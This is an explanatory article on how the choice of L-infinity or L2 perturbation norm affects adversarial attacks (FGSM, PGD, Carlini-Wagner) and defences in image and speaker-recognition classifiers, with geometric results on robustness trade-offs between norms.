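# How the choice of perturbation norm (L-infinity or L2) changes which adversarial defences work in image and audio classification

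## Norms, attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for people to notice. Similarly, a little added noise can make an audio system attribute a voice to the wrong speaker. Researchers have proposed many defences, usually with evidence that they resist small alterations, or perturbations, whose size is commonly measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel or audio sample. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it tracks the perturbation's total energy.

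In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied defences for systems that identify who is talking in a recording. They found that defences acting directly on the audio samples were often the most effective against L-infinity attacks, while defences acting on features computed from the audio often did best against L2 attacks. This difference may come from the norms themselves, or from the size of the perturbations or the strength of each attack. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing exactly what each norm, attack and accuracy figure measures.

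### Two measures of a small change

Write the input as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers: one per pixel for a greyscale image, three per pixel for a colour image, one per sample for audio. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, another list of $d$ numbers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count the altered input as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from $x$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$. That $\varepsilon$ is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The distance is most often one of the Lp norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define as

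$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line length. As $p$ grows, the largest coordinate dominates the sum, and in the limit only that coordinate counts, which is the L-infinity norm. (The literature also has an L1 norm, the plain sum of the absolute changes, and an "L0 norm" that just counts the changed coordinates.)

All the points that an attacker can reach within the budget form a norm ball around $x$. With only two coordinates one can draw it. The L-infinity ball is a square with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. The L2 ball is a circle of radius $\varepsilon$ that fits inside the square and touches the middle of each side. With three coordinates they become a cube and a sphere, and those names stick in higher dimensions. What the cube has and the sphere lacks is corners, the points where every coordinate moves by the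 full $\varepsilon$ at once. In two dimensions a corner lies about $1.41\varepsilon$ from the centre. In $d$ dimensions it lies $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ away. For any perturbation at all,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality holds because the largest squared change is one of the terms in the L2 sum, and the right holds because none of the $d$ terms can exceed that largest one. The left becomes an equality when the perturbation changes only one coordinate, and the right when it changes every coordinate by the same magnitude.

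The gap between the two ends is large. For one second of speech at 16,000 samples per second, $\sqrt{d} \approx 126$. In an input with 10,000 coordinates, an attacker could produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 by changing one coordinate by 1 or every coordinate by 0.01. The L2 norm is the same in both cases, but the L-infinity norm differs by a factor of 100. A defence that replaces each value with the median of its neighbours would remove most of an isolated spike but leave a uniform shift unchanged. Rounding every value to the nearest tenth would instead preserve the spike and remove most of the tiny changes. Real attacks produce neither extreme, but these examples show why "similar size" is ambiguous and why no single factor converts a budget in one norm into a budget in the other.

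Neither norm is a good model of what people see or hear. Carlini and Wagner do not judge which is best and call finding better measures an open research question.

### Attacks with a fixed budget

Most attacks start from the gradient $g$ of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the gradient measures how much it changes with each pixel or audio sample. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The perturbation that raises it most depends on the shape of the ball.

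Under an L-infinity budget each coordinate has its own allowance, and using it up costs the others nothing. So the attacker moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

This is a corner of the cube. Under an L2 budget the coordinates share one allowance, and the best use of it is in proportion to the gradient:

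$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

If the gradient is 100 at one pixel and 1 at another, the sign step changes both pixels equally, while the L2 step changes the first a hundred times as much as the second. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 step "Fast Gradient L2". Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), notes that stepping along the raw gradient can create larger local differences in the image because there is no limit on the change to each pixel.

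The sign step on its own is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that it works because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$. With an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ and weights all of size $m$, the output moves by at most $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the worst-case L-infinity perturbation. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with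 a budget of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

Neural networks are not linear, so a single step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L-infinity version as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right),$$

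where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the true label and $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. At each round the attacker computes the gradient at the current point $x^t$. The projection $\Pi$ brings any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For the cube that means clipping each coordinate separately. For the sphere it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is $\varepsilon$, and the L2 version of PGD also swaps the sign step for the normalised gradient. Attackers usually begin from a random point in the ball and may restart several times.

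Taking more gradient steps makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that correctly classified 87.3% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With an L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

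### Attacks that minimise size

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack (CW2 for short) turns the problem around. It has no budget, and searches instead for the smallest L2 perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner have the attacker minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

Here $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker is aiming for, and $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, before conversion to probabilities. The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second falls as the score for class $t$ rises relative to the other classes' scores. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker finds it by binary search, raising $c$ after a failed attack, lowering it after a successful one, and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. A change of variables keeps every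 pixel within its valid range. The speaker-recognition studies mostly use an untargeted version, which succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong speaker.

An L2 attack can vary considerably with its confidence parameter $\kappa$, which sets how far past the decision boundary the attack must push the input. Once class $t$ leads by $\kappa$, the second term stops falling and the attack only tries to shrink the perturbation. With $\kappa = 0$, the value that Carlini and Wagner used for their main attacks, the result sits next to the boundary, where almost any further disturbance might tip it back to the correct class. With $\kappa = 50$, the wrong class must lead by 50 points of raw score, which generally takes a larger perturbation and makes the example harder to undo.

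### What an accuracy figure measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed inputs. It is worth reporting alongside all other results because a defence that distorts its input can reduce it. Carlini and colleagues point out that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. PGD keeps every perturbation inside one norm ball, so the figure is easy to interpret. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured accuracy, because the attack may have missed perturbations that cause errors.

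CW2 sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so accuracy under it means something different from accuracy under a bounded attack. An unbounded attack will fool an undefended classifier on nearly every input, and a success rate of 100% doesn't show how far the inputs had to move. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report distortion instead of success rate for such attacks. These distances can be converted into robust accuracy at a chosen radius. If the attack needed distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1 on three images, robust accuracy is two thirds at a radius of 0.5 and one third at a radius of 1. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this at every radius and get a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls as the radius grows. The distances an attack finds are upper bounds on the true minimum, so the curve can overstate robustness but can't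 understate it.

The conversion requires those distances to come from attacks on the classifier under test. Many evaluations instead generate CW2 examples against an undefended model, then switch the defence on and count how many are classified correctly. The resulting accuracy measures how well the defence undoes perturbations that were just large enough to fool the undefended model. PGD, by contrast, keeps increasing the loss after the model misclassifies the input, as far as the budget allows. Differences between accuracy on CW2 and PGD examples can therefore reflect perturbation size and the model's confidence in the wrong label, as well as the choice of norm.

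Ranking defences at a single radius can be misleading, even within one norm. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 defences at an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. When Scionis and colleagues increased the L2 budget beyond the reference value, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences in their pool moved at least five places in the ranking.

The relevant measure for a defence against several norms is union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under all of the norm-bounded attacks tested. It cannot be calculated from the accuracy under each attack alone. If a model correctly classifies 70 of 100 images under an L-infinity attack and 70 under an L2 attack, it could classify anywhere from 40 to 70 correctly under both. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to compare attacks input by input before averaging.

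Each of these figures assumes a threat model, which specifies the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence whose designers claim robustness up to an L2 norm of 1.5. Finding adversarial examples with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 would show that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but would not break it. It seems fair to treat other failures across norms the same way. They show how far a defence's protection extends, and refute the defence only if its designers claimed protection beyond that.

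### Families of defence

In adversarial training, developers run an attack on the training data as they go and teach the model to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker chooses a perturbation from $S$ to maximise the loss (the inner problem), and the developer chooses model parameters to minimise that maximum (the outer problem). $S$ is normally a norm ball, so the developer has to choose a norm and a perturbation budget before training starts.

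An input transformation leaves the model unchanged and processes the input first, for instance by rounding, smoothing, compressing or adding noise. It need not be defined in terms of a norm, though it may still work better against some shapes of perturbation than others. Generative purification goes further and rebuilds the input using a model of clean data. Defense-GAN, an image-classification method that Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) adapted to speech in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, searches a generative network's possible outputs for the one closest to the suspect input. The hope is that a network trained only on clean data cannot reproduce the perturbation.

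Certification proves that a prediction will not change within a certain distance of the input, called the certified radius and measured in a stated norm. Empirical testing shows only that the attacks tried have failed. Randomised smoothing, the most relevant certification method here, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Its standard guarantee is for the L2 norm. Joshi and colleagues found that it also performed well against L-infinity attacks on speech, although they had no certificate for that norm.

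### Attackers who know about the defence

A non-adaptive attacker builds adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, without knowing that a defence is in place, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get through it. This distinction is separate from the one between white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only query it. Non-adaptive tests take little effort but make a defence look stronger than it is. Joshi and colleagues left them out for this reason, and Carlini and colleagues consider them of very limited use, following the security principle that one should assume the enemy knows the system.

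Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms all succeeded against it every time.

Some defences resist gradient attacks mainly because they make gradients uninformative, while the adversarial examples remain. The output of rounding, for example, stays flat and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Attackers commonly get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real transformation to compute the loss but replaces it with a smooth function, often the identity, to compute the gradient. How well this works depends on how closely the smooth function approximates the real transformation. Randomised defences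 pose another difficulty, since a gradient from one random draw may not hold for the next. Here the attacker averages the loss over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

An evaluator who skips these steps can mistake an ineffective attack for evidence of a strong defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing gradient-free attacks with gradient-based ones. The gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse, and if they do better, the defence is probably just masking its gradients.

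### From waveform to classifier

Image classifiers generally take pixels directly, but audio classifiers mostly convert raw samples into other features first, which gives a defender more places to intervene. A typical speaker-recognition system starts with the waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, and cuts it into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long. A Fourier transform turns each frame into a spectrum, the amount of energy at each frequency. A bank of filters then pools neighbouring frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones, roughly as human hearing is, and the system takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The baseline system of Joshi and colleagues keeps 80 of these log-mel values per frame. Other systems apply one more transform to obtain mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

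In the pipeline Chen and colleagues describe, the system next appends the features' rates of change over time, normalises their mean and variance to reduce the effects of microphone and room, and drops the frames without speech. The result is a matrix with one row per remaining frame. The classifier condenses this matrix into a single vector for the whole recording and picks a speaker.

Time-domain defences act on the audio samples before feature extraction, by rounding them, smoothing them or adding noise. Frequency filters and audio codecs such as MP3 also take in a waveform and return one, though they work wholly or partly on its frequencies. Feature-level defences act later, on the feature matrix. Chen and colleagues designed one that groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average, and it can be inserted after any of the four feature stages. A few defences combine elements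 of both types. The vocoder that Joshi and colleagues tested computes a log-mel spectrogram from the audio and synthesises a new waveform from it, which then goes through feature extraction.

Audio researchers often report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta},$$

where $P_x$ is the power of the original audio and $P_\delta$ that of the perturbation. Higher means a smaller perturbation, and at 30 dB the audio has a thousand times the perturbation's power. Power is the average squared sample value, so the same quantity equals $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$. SNR is thus the L2 norm again, relative to the loudness of the recording, and a drop of 20 dB means a perturbation with ten times the L2 norm. It does not register whether the energy sits in a few samples or in all of them. A fixed L-infinity budget,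 for its part, permits a much worse SNR on a quiet recording than on a loud one.

In both of these speaker-recognition studies, the attacker normally perturbs the waveform, so the norm and the budget apply there even when the defence works on features. The features are a nonlinear function of the waveform, and Chen and colleagues warn that a small perturbation of the waveform may become a large one in the features. The waveforms within the budget form a cube (L-infinity) or a sphere (L2), but the corresponding features form a different shape, which depends on the recording as well as on the norm.

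## What geometry proves about robustness in different norms

For simple classifiers and simple data, one can work out exactly how robustness in one norm relates to robustness in another, without running any attacks. Several results describe classifiers that resist L-infinity perturbations well but are easy to fool with L2 ones. Another gives conditions under which L2 robustness follows from robustness in other norms. The simplest case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary, where a single formula gives the distance to the boundary in every norm.

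### The distance to a linear boundary

A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, and picks one of two classes according to the sign. To reach the boundary, where the sum is zero, an attacker needs a perturbation with $w \cdot \delta = -(w \cdot x + b)$. Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the sum:

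$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

So the perturbation must have an Lp norm of at least

$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q},$$

and the attacker can always find one of exactly this size. Mathematicians call Lq the dual norm of Lp. The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The L2 distance therefore depends on the L2 norm of the weights, and the L-infinity distance on the sum of their absolute values. The perturbations that achieve these distances are the familiar ones: the sign step for L-infinity and a step along the gradient for L2. An L1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight.

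Suppose classifier A uses a single feature that averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Classifier B adds up 100 weaker features, each averaging 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other. For an input exactly at the positive class's averages, A's sum is 1 and its only weight is 1, so the input is 1 from A's boundary in both norms. B's sum is 20, and its weights have an L1 norm of 100 and an L2 norm of 10, so the input is $20/100 = 0.2$ from B's boundary in L-infinity and $20/10 = 2$ in L2. A is therefore five times as robust as B in L-infinity but only half as robust in L2. An L-infinity attacker can shift all 100 weak features by 0.2 at once, which brings B's sum to zero, with a perturbation of size 0.2. In L2, every shifted feature adds to the perturbation's size, so the same change has size 2.

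*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) points out that, for a linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input's distance to the decision boundary by the same constant. A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget therefore keeps its shape and only stretches or shrinks along the budget axis. The constant depends on the classifier's weights, so changing the norm can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. With curved boundaries, even the shape of the plot can change. The paper gives the example of a parabola in two dimensions, with data points all at an L2 distance of 1 from it. Accuracy under L2 attack stays perfect up to a budget of 1 and then drops to zero at once. Under L-infinity attack it falls in steps, the first at a budget of about 0.71, because the curve runs diagonally near some of the points.

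A designer who has all 101 features need not choose between A and B, and could weight them in any proportion. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best classifiers for data of roughly this kind, where each class is a Gaussian cloud. Let $\mu$ be the list of feature averages for the positive class, and suppose that the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and that the classes are equally common. Against an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the best linear classifier maximises

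$$\frac{w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \|w\|_2}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{w \cdot \mu}{\|w\|_2} - \varepsilon.$$

The budget only subtracts a constant, so the best weights are proportional to $\mu$ whatever the budget. These are also the best weights for clean data, so here L2 robustness costs no clean accuracy. (When one class is more common than the other, Dobriban and colleagues find that the best boundary does move.)

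Against an L-infinity budget, the numerator becomes $\sum_i |w_i| (|\mu_i| - \varepsilon)$. Each feature is worth its average minus the budget, and a feature whose average is smaller than the budget is worse than useless. The best linear classifier shrinks every average by $\varepsilon$ and drops the features that reach zero. With a budget of 0.3, that leaves only A's feature. The formulas above give these accuracies:

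| Weights | Clean accuracy | L-infinity budget of 0.3 | L2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the averages (all 101 features) | 99% | 28% | 89% |
| A's feature only | 84% | 76% | 50% |

The best classifier against L-infinity attacks at this budget ignores the 100 weak features, which removes most of the protection against L2 attacks. The conflict is milder at a smaller budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where the weak features keep some weight, though proportionally less than they would have for L2.

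*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) generalises this by comparing the attacker's norm with the shape of the data. When the two match, as L2 matches a round Gaussian cloud, one classifier is best at every perturbation budget. Otherwise, the attacker can erase features smaller than the budget, and the best classifier changes as the budget grows.

The dual norm plays the same role in models that predict a number instead of a class. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) uses a formula for the expected error under attack in which the attacker's norm enters only through the dual norm of the weights. If a model gives a weight of 1 to each of $s$ features and makes no errors on clean data, an attack of size $r$ produces an expected squared error of $s r^2$ in L2 and $s^2 r^2$ in L-infinity. With 100 features, the L-infinity error is 100 times larger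 for the same value of $r$.

### Balls that barely overlap

In *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020) study only the geometry of the L-infinity and L2 balls. In two dimensions these are a square and a circle, which mostly overlap when their areas are equal. Araujo and colleagues prove that this overlap shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

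If the cube is scaled so that every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, a sphere with the same volume has a radius of about $0.48\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large. The squared coordinates of a random point in the cube average 1/3, so its distance from the centre is close to $\sqrt{d/3} \approx 0.58\sqrt{d}$, with a relative deviation that shrinks as $d$ grows. Nearly all of the cube therefore lies outside the sphere. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the typical distance is 32.0 and the sphere's radius is 26.9. Most of the sphere also lies outside the cube, since a random point in the sphere has about 120 of its 3,072 coordinates outside the range −1 to 1.

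Araujo and colleagues bound the shared fraction of the volume, for large $d$, by roughly

$$\exp\left(-\left(\tfrac{2}{\pi e} - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 d\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 this is about $10^{-13}$. Their table lists $10^{-578}$, as does an earlier version of the argument in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019), where the proof mistakenly took the average squared coordinate to be 2/3. This error does not change the limit, and $10^{-13}$ is still small enough.

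From this they conclude that a defence that works everywhere in the L-infinity ball is unlikely to be effective against L2 attacks. The volumes alone don't establish this, because points outside the cube need not be adversarial. If a linear classifier weights all $d$ coordinates equally, its L2 distances are $\sqrt{d}$ times its L-infinity distances, so robustness throughout the cube implies robustness throughout a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. That sphere contains both the cube and the equal-volume sphere. For a classifier that uses only one coordinate, robustness throughout the cube guarantees an L2 radius of only 1, even though the overlap between the balls is the same.

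Comparing the balls' volumes would be conclusive if adversarial examples were spread evenly through them, and Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on this assumption. But real attackers look for the nearest part of the decision boundary. In the 2019 tests, 70% of the CW2 examples against an undefended network lay inside both balls.

### Two concentric spheres

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) study two classes of data that lie on concentric spheres, one of radius $r_1$ and the other of larger radius $r_2$. They measure a boundary's robustness by its distance from the closest data point. For each norm, they define the decision axis as the boundary on which every point is equally far from the two classes.

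In L2 the decision axis is simply the sphere halfway between the two classes, at a distance of $(r_2 - r_1)/2$ from each. To find a point on the L-infinity axis, start at the north pole of the inner sphere, $(0, \ldots, 0, r_1)$, and rest a small cube on it. Let the cube grow until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. Its centre is now equally far from both classes in L-infinity. If the space has $n$ coordinates and the cube has sides of length $2\Delta$, a touching corner is at $(\Delta, \ldots, \Delta, r_1 + 2\Delta)$, and its distance from the origin must equal $r_2$:

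$$(n-1)\Delta^2 + (r_1 + 2\Delta)^2 = r_2^2.$$

The corner can reach the outer sphere without a large $\Delta$ because $n-1$ sideways coordinates contribute to its length. For fixed radii, the $\Delta$ needed shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The centre of the cube is directly above the pole, so an attacker can reach it from the pole by changing one coordinate by $\Delta$, a perturbation of L2 size $\Delta$. With radii of 1 and 3, $\Delta$ is about 0.87 in three dimensions and 0.05 in 3,072. The halfway sphere is at an L2 distance of 1 from both spheres in every dimension.

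Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks for L-infinity robustness on such spheres and confirmed that L2 attacks became easier as the dimension rose. Schott and colleagues had found that the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did poorly against L2 attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and had described this as overfitting to the L-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the theorem to argue that the network did what it was trained to do, and that the best boundary for L-infinity robustness differs from the best one for L2.

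They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but their own example does not support this. The point on the inner sphere with all coordinates equal to $r_1/\sqrt{n}$ differs by $(r_2 - r_1)/\sqrt{n}$ in every coordinate from the point on the outer sphere with all coordinates equal to $r_2/\sqrt{n}$. Any boundary that separates the classes has to pass between these two points, so it comes within half that L-infinity distance, $(r_2 - r_1)/(2\sqrt{n})$, of at least one of them. The halfway sphere achieves this best possible worst-case distance, because its L2 distance from every data point is at least $(r_2 - r_1)/2$, and the L-infinity distance is always at least the L2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

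So by the paper's measure, the halfway sphere is the best boundary in both norms. With radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, both decision axes have a worst-case L-infinity distance of 0.018. Training only for L-infinity may put the boundary on the L-infinity axis and lose about 95% of the available L2 robustness, but this loss is not necessary for these data.

### Perturbations that exclude each other

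A proof that no classifier can resist two kinds of attack has to cover every possible decision boundary. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) give such a proof for L1 and L-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, every classifier's average error rate is then at least 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

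Their data distribution closely resembles the example of classifiers A and B. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \ldots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $p_0$ is at least 0.5 and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Each weak feature carries very little information when $d$ is large, but their sum is informative. Theorem 1 concerns an L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2. Any classifier's average error rate against the two is at least 1/2.

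The proof uses only one perturbation from each attacker. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the other class, which gives them the same distribution as the weak features of that class, and leaves $x_0$ alone. The L1 attacker flips the sign of $x_0$ and leaves the weak features alone. An input whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$ could then be a positive example after the L-infinity attack or a negative example after the L1 attack. These two kinds of perturbed example have identical distributions, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The accuracies under the two perturbations therefore add up to exactly 1, and stronger attacks can only lower them.

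The theorem is stated for L1 and L-infinity, but Tramèr and Boneh extend it to other dual pairs Lp and Lq with $p < 2$. Shifting all the weak features takes a perturbation of Lp norm $2\alpha d^{1/p - 1/2}$, which grows with $d$ when $p$ is below 2 and shrinks when $p$ is above 2. Flipping the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. So the weak features are the safe ones to rely on when $p$ is below 2, and the strong feature is when $p$ is above 2. At $p = 2$ the size of the weak-feature perturbation does not depend on $d$, and the norm is its own dual, so there is no pair of different norms to compare. The theorem therefore does not itself prove a conflict between L2 and L-infinity.

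A small extension does give a conflict between L-infinity and L2 robustness, though only for this distribution and certain budgets. Flipping $x_0$ changes the input by 2 in every norm, so an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can do it too, and the same proof applies. This is a conflict only if each attack can be resisted on its own. A classifier that sums the weak features has an accuracy of $\Phi(\alpha - 2)$ against that L2 attacker, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it beats chance only when $\alpha$ exceeds 2. With $\alpha = 4$, $p_0 = 0.95$ and $d = 3{,}072$, the weak features give 98% accuracy against the L2 attacker, and the strong feature gives 95% against an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.14, but no classifier can average more than 50% across the two attacks.

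In this example, the L-infinity attacker's perturbation has an L2 norm of $2\alpha = 8$, four times the L2 attacker's budget. If the L2 attacker could also use a norm of 8, it could erase the weak features as well, and neither set of features would be safe. The conflict therefore depends on the two budgets as well as the two norms.

### Robustness to L1 and L-infinity together

The results so far concern what a classifier may lose in one norm by being robust in another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, asked what it gains. Suppose a classifier's prediction does not change anywhere in an L1 ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ or an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$, and neither ball contains the other. The largest L2 ball that fits inside their union then has a radius of

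$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

This is the distance to the nearest point outside both balls. Such a point has one coordinate at the L-infinity limit, and its other coordinates share the rest of the L1 limit equally.

In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) apply this formula to CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon_1 = 12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255 \approx 0.031$. It gives an L2 radius of 0.218, less than half the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Nearly all of this radius comes from robustness to the L1 ball, which alone guarantees $12/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.217$, while robustness to the L-infinity ball alone guarantees only 0.031.

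For a linear classifier the guarantee is much better. If both balls lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so does every point on a straight line between them, and therefore the whole convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both balls. The largest L2 ball inside the hull has a radius of

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - a + a^2}},$$

where $a$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. For CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5 and $a$ is 0.5, so the radius is $12/\sqrt{382.25} \approx 0.614$. Croce and Hein report 0.6178, which does not quite follow from their formula. The difference is unimportant, since either value is above 0.5.

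The distance formula gives almost the same number. Let $m$ be the classifier's margin $|w \cdot x + b|$. Robustness to the two balls means $\|w\|_\infty \le m/\varepsilon_1$ and $\|w\|_1 \le m/\varepsilon_\infty$. For any weights, $\|w\|_2^2 \le \|w\|_1 \|w\|_\infty$, so the L2 distance $m/\|w\|_2$ is at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_\infty}$, which is again about 0.614. Classifier B meets this bound exactly, since its L1 distance is 20, its L-infinity distance is 0.2, and its L2 distance is $\sqrt{20 \times 0.2} = 2$.

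This result is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's. Croce and Hein show what follows if a classifier is robust to both L1 and L-infinity, and in Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem no classifier can be robust to both at the budgets they chose. The result also guarantees little for someone who trains only against L-infinity, because only the L1 condition rules out classifiers like A.

The hull result is less certain for neural networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network is linear within separate regions of the input space, and Croce and Hein's proof for networks applies only within the region around a given input. Outside that region, the decision boundary can bend into the space that is inside the hull but outside both balls. Tramèr and Boneh found settings where a non-linear classifier can resist both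 L1 and L-infinity attacks, but no classifier can resist an attacker who blends the two. Croce and Hein conjecture that the hull result holds approximately for real networks. One test gives this some support: several pairs of radii with the same hull radius, but very different union radii, led to similar L2 robustness.

### How well real data fit these models

Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily imply that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. In these distributions, the classes overlap and the weak features are independent of one another, whereas neighbouring pixels or audio samples are strongly correlated. They suspect that networks trained on real data nonetheless learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the weak features.

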